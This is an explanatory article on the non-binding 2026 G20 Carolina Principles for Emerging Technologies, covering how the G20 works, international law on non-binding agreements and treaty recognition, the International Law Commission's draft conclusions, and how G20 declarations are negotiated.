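# Non-binding G20 and multilateral principles on emerging technologies, and national sovereignty in their governance

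## What the G20 is and what its AI principles are

The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies are 24 principles on how governments should fund, test and regulate new technologies. Ministers from the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies, agreed on them in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026. The principles create no legal obligation. Since 2019, several international bodies have issued non-binding texts like this, in which governments jointly state how they want artificial intelligence (AI) and similar technologies to develop.

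The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026, so the US Department of Commerce and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy hosted the Chapel Hill meeting on 1 and 2 September. The presidency rotates each year, and the member that holds it chairs the meetings, sets the agenda and drafts the texts. The host's own account, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), records agreement by consensus, meaning that no participating member objected. Company heads joined the ministers, with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attending in person and Elon Musk by video. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) describes this guest list as unusual for a meeting of governments.

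Ministers adopted three documents. The longest, the G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement (2026), has six "pillars" on policy frameworks that favour innovation, AI in public services, workforce skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives (2026) are nine aims for teaching people to use and build AI. Companies, universities and research institutions can support those aims voluntarily through a companion arrangement, the AI Prosperity Compact. The third document, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), has seven principles on research, eight on testing and bringing products to market, and nine on adoption. It covers AI under the broader phrase "emerging technologies" and never uses the words "artificial intelligence", which appear only in the other two documents, although the press covered it as an AI accord.

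In an identical sentence in the Ministerial Statement and the Carolina Principles, the ministers ask each government to write its own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", though members may still take part in international discussions. Sovereignty here means a state's authority to decide its own laws and policies without outside direction. The AI Prosperity Objectives do not contain this sentence, but they also defer to "national circumstances" and to each member's existing law.

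The adopted text does not call on governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies, although a Bloomberg report in The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), described it that way. Before the meeting, The Next Web had reported that the United States would ask the other members not to build new institutions for governing AI. A government could set up an AI regulator and still follow the two closest principles in the text, which are to apply existing sector-specific rules "where appropriate" and to limit new regulation to gaps in existing law.

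### A forum without a charter

The G20 consists of the European Union, the African Union and 19 countries. Five of the countries are in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Argentina) and four are in western Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy). The other ten are Russia, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, India, China, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia and Australia. Together the members account for about 85% of world GDP and about 75% of international trade, according to *The G20*, a web page by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT). Their share of the world's population is about two thirds according to the G20's own website, but around 80% according to DFAT's page.

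The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. National leaders have met every year since 2008, when the global financial crisis required decisions that finance ministers could not make alone. The agenda has since expanded to include health, climate, energy and AI.

The G20 has no charter or founding treaty that gives it powers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G20 Do?*, it also has no headquarters, offices or staff, and its agreements lack the force of international law. The member holding the presidency sets up a temporary secretariat for the year, according to the GPFI, a G20 partnership on access to financial services. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Group of Twenty* attributes the forum's informality and the importance of its presidency to this lack of an administration of its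 own. The G20 therefore cannot pass a law, fine a member or order a government to change its rules. Some members can do such things within their own territory. The European Union, for instance, has a binding AI Act, but its power to make such laws comes from its own treaties, not from its G20 membership.

An informal body also has few ways to stop a host from deciding who attends. In *America Welcomes a New G20*, published in December 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio (2025) announced that South Africa would not be invited during the American presidency and that Poland would join the meetings instead. He accused the South African government of ignoring US objections to texts during its own presidency that year. Bizcommunity's *G20 rift widens as South Africa excluded from key finance discussions* (2026) reported that South Africa's finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, confirmed the following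 April that his country had no accreditation for that month's G20 meetings. An analysis from the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, treats the exclusion as an unprecedented breach of protocol, on the grounds that members should decide membership by consensus.

The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that all the G20 nations had endorsed the principles, according to The Star. The documents open in narrower terms, in the name of "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill". Lutnick's "all" most likely means all who attended, because South Africa remains a member but was shut out for the year. The agreement was still broad, since China and Russia were among the supporters.

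### Ministers' texts and leaders' texts

G20 ministers adopt texts on their own fields, such as finance, health or digital policy, and leaders adopt a declaration covering the whole agenda at the annual summit. Neither is legally binding, but a leaders' text carries more political weight because a president or prime minister can speak for the whole government, which a commerce minister usually cannot do. Separate groups of ministers may treat the same technology differently. For example, G20 finance ministers and central bank governors were finishing a meeting in Asheville on 31 August and 1 September 2026, as the Chapel Hill meeting was starting. They backed investment in AI but also called for financial stability and stronger measures against financial crime, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026).

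Ministers' texts often travel upwards, and the G20's earlier principles on AI show the route. On 22 May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted a recommendation on AI. Less than three weeks later, at Tsukuba in Japan, G20 trade and digital ministers attached most of its wording to their own statement as the G20 AI Principles. The G20 (2019) ministerial statement describes the annex as "non-binding". It contains five principles for everyone who develops or uses AI:

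- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Five recommendations on government policy follow, on matters such as research funding and worker training. The ministers "support" the principles but only "take note" of the recommendations, which means acknowledging them without backing them. At their Osaka summit later in June, G20 leaders declared that they "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles".

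In both the Ministerial Statement and the AI Prosperity Objectives, the Chapel Hill ministers acknowledged the 2019 principles as part of the G20's earlier work, and they did not withdraw them. The G20 therefore has two sets of principles relevant to AI. The 2019 principles describe how people and organisations should handle AI systems, and include advice to governments. The Carolina Principles are all addressed to governments, and most of them concern how to move technologies from the laboratory into use faster.

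When ministers fail to agree, the presidency may publish a text in its own name. This happened in September 2025, when the United States rejected a draft declaration by digital ministers in Cape Town and South Africa issued a chair's declaration instead. A ministers' declaration would not have bound anyone either, so Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025) overstates the difference when it contrasts this outcome with "a binding commitment for the G20 as a whole". But South Africa could no longer present the text as the members' common position. The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), from an AI task force that met in Cape Town on 30 September, also appeared under the chair's name.

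The United States then stayed away from the Johannesburg summit in November. Chatham House's *How the US could leverage its G20 presidency after a year of opposition* (2025) predicted that Washington, as host, was unlikely to seek grand multilateral consensus but might make progress on a narrower agenda. That forecast held up well, at least on technology. Within a year of rejecting the Cape Town draft, the United States had a consensus text of its own.

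The G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) sets out three themes, which are economic growth, energy and "innovation through technology". According to The Star, the Carolina Principles are due to go before the leaders for formal adoption. The leaders could adopt them, welcome them as their predecessors welcomed the earlier AI principles in Osaka, or use less supportive wording.

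The sherpas, the personal representatives who negotiate for each leader, work out the wording of the leaders' declaration. They discussed a draft at their third meeting, in Washington, and Russia's sherpa, Denis Agafonov, briefed journalists afterwards. On 3 October Kommersant published *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026), whose title translates as "On the way to the G20 summit, everything is going to plan". But on 4 December RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026) reported a Russian ambassador's remark that members still disagreed over some sections of the draft.

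### Treaties, soft law, declarations and principles

A treaty is a written agreement between states, binding under international law, whatever its title. Soft law consists of written international commitments or standards that governments adopt without intending to bind themselves legally. A declaration is a joint statement of governments' aims or views, and so are ministers' "statements" and leaders' "communiqués". A principle is a general statement of what to aim for that leaves the means open. A declaration may contain principles, as the Tsukuba statement does in its annex, and both normally count as soft law.

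A shared flat has an equivalent of all four. The lease is like a treaty, because anyone who breaks it may end up in court. The house rules on the fridge are like soft law, because everybody agreed to them but breaking them brings only complaints, not a lawsuit. A group message after a house meeting saying that everyone wants a cleaner kitchen is like a declaration, and "Leave the kitchen as you found it" is a principle.

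According to the notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), OECD "Decisions" legally bind every member that does not abstain, while "Recommendations" are not legally binding. A Recommendation is a political commitment, and the OECD expects governments that adhere to one to do their best to carry it out. The G20 has no equivalent of an OECD Decision, so everything it adopts on AI is non-binding.

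### Who else issues AI principles

The OECD has 38 member countries, a founding convention and a permanent staff. Non-member governments may also sign up to its AI Recommendation. The Group of Seven (G7) is a smaller club of advanced democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every member state of the United Nations (UN) has one vote in the General Assembly. UNESCO is the UN's agency for education, science and culture. BRICS takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and has since admitted other emerging economies.

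The AI summits are international meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. They have no fixed membership, and each government decides whether to sign the closing text. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) recalled that Vice President JD Vance had used the 2025 Paris summit to shift attention "from safety to opportunity". The United States declined to sign the Paris statement.

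| Year | Body | Text | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OECD | Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence | 22 May; revised 8 November 2023 and 3 May 2024 |
| 2019 | G20 | G20 AI Principles | Ministers, 9 June; welcomed by leaders later that month |
| 2021 | UNESCO | Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | Member states at the General Conference |
| 2023 | G7 | Hiroshima Process guiding principles and code of conduct | G7 leaders |
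| 2023 | AI summits | Bletchley Declaration | Governments at the first summit |
| 2024 | UN General Assembly | Resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Member states, without a vote |
| 2025 | AI summits | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Governments that chose to sign |
| 2025 | BRICS | Leaders' statement on the global governance of AI | BRICS leaders |
| 2026 | G20 | Carolina Principles | Ministers, 2 September; before leaders in December |

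None of these texts is a treaty, yet governments spend months negotiating them and occasionally refuse to sign. Observers give different reasons for this effort. One diplomat described the G20 to the Institute for Security Studies as a "ginger group", meaning one that prods other bodies, such as the United Nations or the World Trade Organization, into taking decisions. According to The Next Web, national governments cite agreed G20 language when they act. Both accounts are harder to apply to the Carolina Principles, because the ministers who supported them also called on each member to develop its own policies.

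## What "non-binding" means in international law

A state that breaks a treaty must stop the breach and repair the damage. The wronged state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts such as suspending its own obligations towards the offender. It may also sue if both states have accepted the authority of an international court. None of this applies to a non-binding text. If Brazil passed a sweeping AI law that went against the Carolina Principles, the United States could protest or withdraw benefits it had no obligation to provide, but it would have no legal claim.

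Governments sometimes disagree about whether a text they have adopted is binding. According to Santalova (2026), in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, an arbitration between Rwanda and the United Kingdom over their asylum partnership raised this question and produced an award in May 2026. Courts and arbitrators settle such disputes by asking whether the states intended to be legally bound.

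### How courts recognise a treaty

The rule that a treaty's title does not matter comes from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Its definition of a treaty covers only agreements "governed by international law". The negotiators added this phrase because they knew that governments also make agreements without legal force, according to the drafting record discussed in Forteau (2025), *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*. Mathias Forteau, a French lawyer, leads the United Nations' current work on such agreements.

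The convention does not list the signs of an intention to be bound. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has worked them out case by case. Two of its judgments concern documents similar to those that summits produce.

In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Türkiye met in Brussels and gave the press a joint communiqué, which neither had signed or initialled. It recorded their decision that the ICJ should resolve their dispute over the Aegean continental shelf, the seabed off their coasts. The next year Greece brought the case alone. Türkiye maintained that the two governments still had to agree on the terms of a joint submission. In its 1978 judgment, *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf*, the Court said it knew of no rule that prevented a joint communiqué from being a binding agreement. Whether this one was binding depended on its "actual terms" and the circumstances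 in which the two leaders drew it up. Before and after the Brussels meeting, both governments had spoken of negotiating a joint submission. The Court concluded that they had made no immediate and unconditional commitment to let either one sue alone, so it could not hear the case.

In *Qatar v. Bahrain*, the ICJ held that the signed minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement. The foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had signed them in Doha in December 1990. The minutes gave Saudi Arabia until the following May to mediate a dispute over islands and sea boundaries, after which Qatar and Bahrain could take it to the ICJ. When Qatar did so, Bahrain's foreign minister said he had meant to sign only a political understanding and not a legal commitment, because Bahrain's constitution required legislation before a treaty about territory could take effect.

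The Court rejected this argument in 1994. The minutes listed commitments that both governments had accepted, rather than just summarising a discussion, and so created rights and obligations. Having signed them, the minister could not later say that he had intended something weaker. "Intention" in this area of law therefore means the intention shown by the words and circumstances, regardless of what a minister privately had in mind.

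Later cases confirm that a document's title matters little. In 2017 the ICJ held that a memorandum of understanding between Somalia and Kenya was a treaty, partly because it had a provision on its entry into force, although many governments use that title for texts they do not want to be binding. In 2025, in a case between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, the Court held that a document called the "Bata Convention" was not a treaty with legal force between them. A signature does not settle whether a document is binding either. The presidents of Bolivia and Chile signed a joint declaration at Charaña in 1975, but in 2018 the Court classed it as a political document because of its overall language.

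Courts also look at what governments did after adopting a text, though this is the most contested kind of evidence. In *Statement on the Second and Third Reports on Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (2026), Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the UN body studying the subject, doubts that later conduct can turn a non-binding text into a treaty. He thinks it might instead create a new obligation, separate from the original text. For most governments the practical result would be the same, but the obligation's start date could differ by years.

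### The International Law Commission's current work

That body is the International Law Commission, a group of lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to clarify and develop international law. It took up the topic in 2023 and appointed Forteau as special rapporteur, the member who drafts proposals for the others to debate (International Law Commission, *Non-legally binding international agreements*, 2025).

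Forteau's second report, dated February 2025, covers terminology, scope and the difference between treaties and non-binding agreements, and proposes six "draft conclusions". A UN funding crisis shortened the 2025 session, so the Commission did not debate the report until 2026. By then Forteau had written a third report, which adds governments' comments, an analysis of the Gabon judgment and preliminary remarks on legal effects.

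The Commission debated both reports between 6 and 19 May 2026. Its Drafting Committee then merged the six proposals into five:

- **Conclusion 1** limits the subject to non-legally binding international agreements and gives the aim as "elements of clarification".
- **Conclusion 2** leaves untouched the procedures that states and international organisations follow in drafting and adopting such agreements.
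- **Conclusion 3** defines them as written agreements between states, international organisations or both, which "as such" create no rights or obligations and have no other binding legal effects under international law. Agreements by ministries, regions and state agencies count.
- **Conclusion 4** makes the participants' intention decisive. Where the text does not state it expressly, a reader can establish it from several elements, taken as a whole and case by case.
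- **Conclusion 5** treats an express statement that the text is not legally binding as "normally sufficient" to identify that intention.

The full Commission provisionally adopted all five conclusions on 5 June and approved the report chapter on the topic on 27 July, according to the International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026) Daily Bulletin* (2026). It adopted commentaries along with them, as the International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026) notes. Governments began discussing the Commission's report in the General Assembly's legal committee on 26 October. The conclusions can still change, and they will not be binding even in final form.

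They also leave out a list of the elements that show intention, which is the part that would help a government lawyer most. Forteau plans to propose one in 2027. Oyarzábal told the Commission he was "puzzled" by the delay, given how much material Forteau had already collected.

Commission members argued longest over words that could shift the boundary between law and politics. Governments had already disagreed over the term "agreement" before the Commission did. By Forteau's count, 19 delegations, including the United States, opposed it in 2024, 15 accepted it and seven took no firm position. Many foreign ministries tell their staff to avoid the word in non-binding texts, so "non-binding agreement" seems contradictory to them. The Commission has kept the term for now, mainly because the alternatives are worse. "Instrument", which 11 delegations preferred, would also cover statements by a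 single state.

Conclusion 5 caused a sharper dispute. Forteau had first proposed that an express statement should be "sufficient". Some members wanted it to create a presumption that the text was not binding. Others feared that governments could then write firm obligations and cancel them with one sentence, as Fife (2026), chair of the Drafting Committee, explained to the Commission in *Non-legally binding international agreements*. A text might be labelled non-binding, for instance, but still require disputes to go to a tribunal. The word "normally" is the compromise. Oyarzábal opposed any such qualification because he thought it undermines the priority of governments' express statements. He has a point about predictability, but *Qatar v. Bahrain* suggests that courts would read the whole text anyway.

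Some documents mix binding and non-binding provisions. Forteau thinks one international obligation is enough to make a text a treaty. Another Commission member, Louis Savadogo of Burkina Faso, raised two difficult cases on piracy, the Yaoundé Code of Conduct and the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code of Conduct, which are each expressly non-binding except for a single provision. Forteau promised to address such cases in the commentary, according to Santalova, who was in Geneva as an assistant to the Commission's Russian member.

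### Whether the Commission's topic covers G20 declarations

G20 texts fit the definition in conclusion 3 in form. They are written and multilateral, and the participants are states plus two international organisations, the European Union and the African Union. A text qualifies whether ministers or leaders adopt it. Forteau uses the G20 as an example, noting that many G20 and BRICS summit declarations contain the verb "agree".

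The doubt is whether a document's content brings it within the topic. According to Fife, Forteau explained that the topic covers documents containing commitments, not every political agreement. Oyarzábal would exclude a joint communiqué that contains only political declarations. The Drafting Committee did not settle where a commitment begins, because it removed "mutual commitment" from the definition and, like the Vienna Convention, left "agreement" undefined.

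A G20 declaration in which leaders agree to take a specific action by a specific date therefore probably falls within the topic. The Carolina Principles are a borderline case because ministers support a list of policies, which is more than an exchange of views, but each government chooses how to act on it. Forteau also treats a resolution of an international organisation as that organisation's own act, not as an agreement among its members. On this view, the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI would fall outside the topic, even though the G20 principles that copied most of it could fall within it.

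Falling outside would not make a text any more binding. It would only mean that the Commission's guidance was not written for it.

### The tests applied to the Carolina Principles

An express statement of whether a text is binding usually settles the question, so the analysis starts there. The Carolina Principles do not depend on a label like the "non-binding" one in the 2019 G20 AI Principles, because everything else about them indicates that they are non-binding.

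The main verbs in the principles are "support" and "aim to", whereas treaties normally use "shall". A government that supports a principle approves of it, and one that aims to do something promises an effort at most. The minutes in *Qatar v. Bahrain* fixed what would happen after a given month, so a judge could tell whether either side had kept to them. A promise to "aim" gives a judge no date on which to find that a government has failed. The principles vary in strength, but none of them needs to be read as a legal duty.

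The text also has none of the usual treaty provisions on signature, ratification (the step by which a state confirms its consent, often after a vote in parliament) or entry into force. The ICJ relied on an entry-into-force provision when it found that Kenya and Somalia had made a treaty.

Officials said that China had "signed" the principles. The text has no provision for signature, so they most likely meant that China joined the consensus. Even an actual signature would not have made the principles binding. The presidents who signed at Charaña did not create a treaty, and the minutes that ministers signed at Doha were a treaty because of the commitments they contained.

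As for the circumstances, the G20 has no power to make law, and few of its ministers could commit their states to a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can bind their states by virtue of their office. Other ministers normally need written authority, which commerce and technology ministers do not usually bring to a G20 meeting. Leaders adopting the principles in Miami would have the power to bind their states, but the wording would remain the same, and a president's approval does not by itself make a text a treaty.

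Three months after Chapel Hill, there is little later conduct to examine. If governments registered the principles with the UN as a treaty, asked their parliaments to ratify them or accused one another of legally breaching them, a court could treat that as evidence that the principles are binding. The sentence on preserving national sovereignty need not create a new obligation. States already have a legal duty to respect each other's sovereignty, and two members of the Commission, Hong Thao Nguyen of Viet Nam and Xinmin Ma of China, observed that a non-binding agreement can refer to existing duties without creating new ones.

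So the Carolina Principles are not a treaty, and the case is not close.

### The legal effects that can remain

A non-binding text can still matter in a legal argument. *First report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2024) treats this as a starting point for the whole topic, and the words "as such" in conclusion 3 leave room for it. Some members of the Commission found it paradoxical that non-legal texts could have legal effects. Oyarzábal, once a sceptic, told the Commission he had come to accept that they can, but he still wants it to stay with established law and say little.

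**Evidence of customary law.** Customary law consists of unwritten rules that bind states generally. Such a rule exists when states follow a widespread and consistent practice because they believe the law requires or permits it. Non-binding texts can help to prove that belief. In a 1986 case about American support for armed rebels in Nicaragua, the ICJ cited the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political text adopted by 35 states, as evidence that the United States accepted the bans on using force and on intervening in other states as customary rules.

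The Helsinki text was useful because the states had written about how they must treat one another, whereas the Carolina Principles are mostly advice on good policy. A minister who supports limiting new regulation to gaps in existing law is not saying that international law forbids anything more. Even if all members followed the advice for twenty years, a court would need evidence that they felt legally obliged to. The sovereignty sentence is a partial exception because a lawyer could cite it as further evidence that states value an existing rule, but it would add very little to the large body of stronger evidence for that rule.

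A non-binding agreement can affect how a treaty is interpreted. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a court must take account of the parties' later agreements about a treaty's meaning, and of later practice that shows such an agreement. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that such an agreement need not be binding. For example, in an arbitration between the United States and the United Kingdom over airport charges at Heathrow, the tribunal decided in 1992 that a memorandum of understanding between the two countries created no independent obligations, but used it to help interpret their air services treaty.

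For this to happen, the text must concern the meaning of the treaty, and all the treaty's parties must share the understanding. The second condition rules out the big multilateral treaties. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has more than 160 members, most of which had no part in the Chapel Hill meeting. A treaty among a few G20 members, such as the trade agreement between Canada, Mexico and the United States, could in theory meet this condition. One of the three countries would still have to show that general principles on emerging technologies were meant to explain a particular article of that agreement, which would be hard. A court could give the principles some lesser weight as background, but it would not have to follow them.

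Good faith requires states to carry out their treaties honestly and not evade them by tricks. The ICJ held in 1988, in a case between Nicaragua and Honduras, that good faith is not a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist. It governs how a state performs a duty, so it does not apply when a text contains no duty. A government that supported the Carolina Principles and then ignored them would look insincere but would not have broken any law.

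A state can bind itself by making a public promise on its own. The ICJ decided in 1974 that France had done this by announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. The promise must be clear and the state must intend to be bound by it, so wording such as "aim to" does not qualify.

**Estoppel** stops a state from going back on a clear statement when another state has relied on it and suffered as a result, or when the first state has gained from that reliance. Bolivia tried this argument against Chile, citing decades of Chilean statements about negotiating Bolivia's access to the Pacific. The argument failed in 2018 because Bolivia could not show that it had changed its position in reliance on those statements.

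Suppose Indonesia loosened its rules on testing new technologies because it expected Japan to do the same, and Japan then tightened its own. To justify its reliance, Indonesia would need a clear statement from Japan about what it would do. The Carolina Principles contain no such statement by any individual member and ask every government to write its own policies, so reliance would be hard to justify. Santalova reports that Commission members were especially cautious about estoppel and good faith. That caution seems right for texts like this one, because governments would stop making vague ministerial statements, or make them even vaguer, if those statements could lead to lawsuits.

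Of the four effects, the Carolina Principles could realistically have only one, helping in interpretation, and only to a limited extent. Separately, a national legislature or agency can copy non-binding principles into rules that bind people and companies, but the legal force of those rules comes from national law.

### Why governments choose non-binding texts

The political scientist Charles Lipson gave the explanation that is still standard in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991). He argued that governments choose informal agreements to settle matters quickly, keep the terms out of public view, be able to change them later and avoid ratification. His examples include the end of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when the American promise to remove missiles from Türkiye had to be fast and secret, which a treaty would not have been.

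Three of these reasons fit the G20 well. Speed matters because each presidency has one year to produce results, while the Vienna Convention itself, adopted in 1969, did not enter into force until 1980. Flexibility matters because technology and governments change. A member can drop a G20 principle without a withdrawal procedure, and the next presidency can propose a different set. Ratification is a serious obstacle in the United States, where the Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, although presidents can make some binding agreements without it.

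Secrecy is a poor explanation for the G20's use of non-binding principles, since the G20 publishes them and wants companies and other governments to read them. Lipson's broader point about visibility still applies, because a government damages its reputation more by breaking a treaty than by quietly neglecting a ministerial statement. These milder consequences make governments more willing to commit, but they also make the commitment less valuable to everyone else.

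The main objection to non-binding agreements is that they let ministers settle policy among themselves without asking their parliaments. Oyarzábal warned in the Commission that such agreements could become a way around the congressional approval that some constitutions require for treaties. He was worried about texts that become binding through later conduct. *Qatar v. Bahrain* shows that the danger is real, since the Court held Bahrain to minutes that had not gone through the procedure in its constitution.

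Defenders reply that a truly non-binding text does not reduce parliament's powers. Legislators can still pass a law that contradicts the text, and the government cannot argue that an international obligation forbids that law. Requiring a vote on each declaration might also backfire. One speaker at a Council of Europe workshop on non-binding instruments suggested that more formality could push states towards even looser arrangements, which would be harder for a parliament to keep track of.

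The reply works well for legislation but less well for what a government can do without legislation. A ministry can often redirect research money, rewrite guidance to regulators or start a testing programme on its own authority, and the Carolina Principles deal with matters of this kind. Some countries have chosen a middle course. Spain has regulated non-binding agreements by statute since 2014, and since 2023 American law has required the executive to report significant ones to Congress. A reporting duty gives legislators information but no veto, which seems proportionate for a text they can override with an ordinary law.

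## How the text of a declaration is negotiated

Four groups usually work on a G20 text in turn. The presidency chooses the priorities and writes a first draft. Officials from the members' ministries negotiate the wording in a working group, and ministers adopt the result at their own meeting. The sherpas then decide how much of it to include in the leaders' declaration.

No formal rules require this order. The *G20@20 Review*, the G20's review of its own work (2025), traces most of it to practices from before 2008, which leaders reaffirmed at Cannes in 2011. Of the 20 members that answered the review's survey, 80% thought this informality appropriate. Some argued that the G20 had been able to reach consensus because its commitments were non-binding, and warned against stricter monitoring of them.

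### The presidency's first draft

A declaration's content depends heavily on what the presidency asks officials to discuss. G20 officials work in two tracks. Finance ministries and central banks run the Finance Track, and the sherpas supervise nearly everything else in the Sherpa Track. By 2025 the tracks had 21 working groups in total, and almost every member complained that the growing number had made the G20 lose focus. The United States kept four for its 2026 presidency, on trade, energy, innovation, and growth and deregulation. The innovation group belongs to the Sherpa Track, according to *Back to Basics* (2026), a report on the sherpas' first meeting in the trade publication Palm Oil Magazine.

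The G20's *Working Groups*, a copy of a page from the presidency's website, sets out the American plan for that group. The group's goal was "identifying shared principles that foster sovereign policy frameworks", and its subjects included standards, supply chains and skilled workforces. Three of the six pillars in the Ministerial Statement cover the same subjects. In that statement the ministers also aim to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks", which is close to the wording the host had used before the Chapel Hill meeting. Any delegation could still have proposed the longer sentence about preserving national sovereignty.

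Other governments had months to react. At the first sherpa meeting, in December 2025, Indonesia's sherpa, Edi Pambudi, publicly welcomed the American emphasis on lighter regulation and new technologies. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, later told ministers that the innovation group had finalised the Carolina Principles within a few months (Gökkoyun, 2026, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* ["US calls on G20 members for 'common principles' on technology"]).

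The host has an advantage because it writes the first draft. A delegation that dislikes a sentence has to object, explain why and offer better wording, and it cannot do this for every line without looking obstructive. But a failed meeting embarrasses the host more than anyone else, and the other members can use that as leverage, especially near the deadline.

The two American agencies that hosted the Chapel Hill meeting each led one day, with Kratsios leading the first and Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, the second. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* describes the agencies as competing for influence over AI policy, which a White House spokesperson denied. Both science and trade ministers attended. Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) ("G20 innovation ministers meet in North Carolina") reports that the trade discussions covered intellectual property,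 standards and supply chains. These are the last three pillars of the statement.

Outside groups also try to influence drafts, with uneven success. When the G20 review asked members whose contributions they valued most, 95% picked the business group, 80% the think tanks and 50% the trade unions. Only a quarter of members thought the arrangements for consulting such groups worked. According to the Stimson Center (2026), one of the organisers, the think tanks planned to release their main recommendations in the run-up to the Miami summit. That may be early enough to influence the leaders' declaration, but the Carolina Principles were already finished.

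### Brackets and consensus

Negotiators put square brackets around words that they have not yet agreed. Suppose a presidency proposes that "Members will review their rules on delivery drones every two years." One delegation will accept only "aim to", another rejects the deadline, and someone else wants a qualifier. The next version might look like this:

> Members [will] [aim to] review their rules on delivery drones [every two years] [, where appropriate].

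The officials then try to remove the brackets. They can delete the disputed words, find a vaguer term that everyone accepts, or trade a concession here for a gain in another paragraph. In this made-up case, they might settle on "Members aim to review their rules on delivery drones, where appropriate," which no longer includes the promise or the deadline. The officials refer any brackets they cannot remove to more senior people, who have the authority to make bigger trades.

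Consensus requires only that no participating member objects, so a government can let through a sentence it dislikes. But any one member can block a paragraph or a whole document, and negotiators often treat no part of the text as agreed until all of it is. A dispute about tariffs can therefore hold up a paragraph on AI that no one opposes.

Members have mixed views on how well this works. In the review's survey, 45% rated the G20 as effective at building consensus on policy, and 75% thought its overall effectiveness had declined over time.

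Drafts normally stay private. When members proposed an online archive of G20 documents, several wanted draft texts kept in a secure area open only to members, guests and international organisations. Without a leaked draft or a delegate's account, readers of the finished text cannot reliably tell who asked for a qualifier or what argument led to it.

### The ranking of verbs

Ministers and leaders signal how strongly they approve of a document by the verb they choose. The G20 has no official scale for these verbs, so diplomats rank them by custom.

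| Verb | What it usually signals | A G20 example |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse | Leaders give the document their full backing | Principles on protecting children online, Rome 2021 |
| Welcome | Leaders approve of the document, with less commitment to it | G20 AI Principles, Osaka 2019 |
| Take note | Leaders know about the document but express no view of its merits | Policy options on digital business models, Riyadh 2020 |

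In the Riyadh declaration, leaders took note of the policy options but welcomed two other digital documents. Negotiators are unlikely to have varied the verb by accident. At Chapel Hill, ministers acknowledged the G20 AI Principles, which leaders had welcomed seven years earlier. "Acknowledge" is close to "take note" and less approving than "welcome", though ministers recalling an old text have less reason to praise it than leaders receiving a new one.

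Verbs also vary within a document, depending on how firmly governments promise to act. In the G20 Ministerial Statement, the ministers "will pursue practical measures" to bring AI into public services, but on regulation they only "aim to" build policy frameworks informed by the Carolina Principles.

### What Washington asked for and what the ministers adopted

The United States made two requests public before the meeting. A White House official told Reuters that the US would press members "not to set up new regulatory organizations to oversee AI development" (quoted by Axios). Reuters also saw the speech Kratsios planned to give. Countries that joined the principles would agree to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations" (Rozen, 2026).

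The adopted text does not include the request about regulators, although press reports said it did. The G20 principles do favour existing sector-specific rules, partly because the bodies that apply them already have expertise and enforcement tools. The principles would also give regulators flexibility where those rules "do not fit neatly". A government could quote these passages to argue against a new AI agency.

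No published draft or delegate's account shows that the request was ever in the text, so its absence does not show that other delegations struck it out. The official described what the United States would press for, which it could do in speeches and private meetings. David Sacks, an outside adviser to President Trump, did so by video at Chapel Hill, where he told the ministers that a thicket of laws already applied to AI. Kratsios assured them that adopting the principles did not mean standardising their regulatory institutions.

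A G20 promise to create no new regulators would also have been awkward for the host, the United States. According to Axios, the Trump administration was still debating an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

The second request was much more successful. The adopted principle is to "focus any new regulation on novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". Focusing new rules on novel matters still allows some exceptions, which reserving them for such matters would not. The rest of the principle limits those exceptions, since new rules should fill gaps and not duplicate existing protections.

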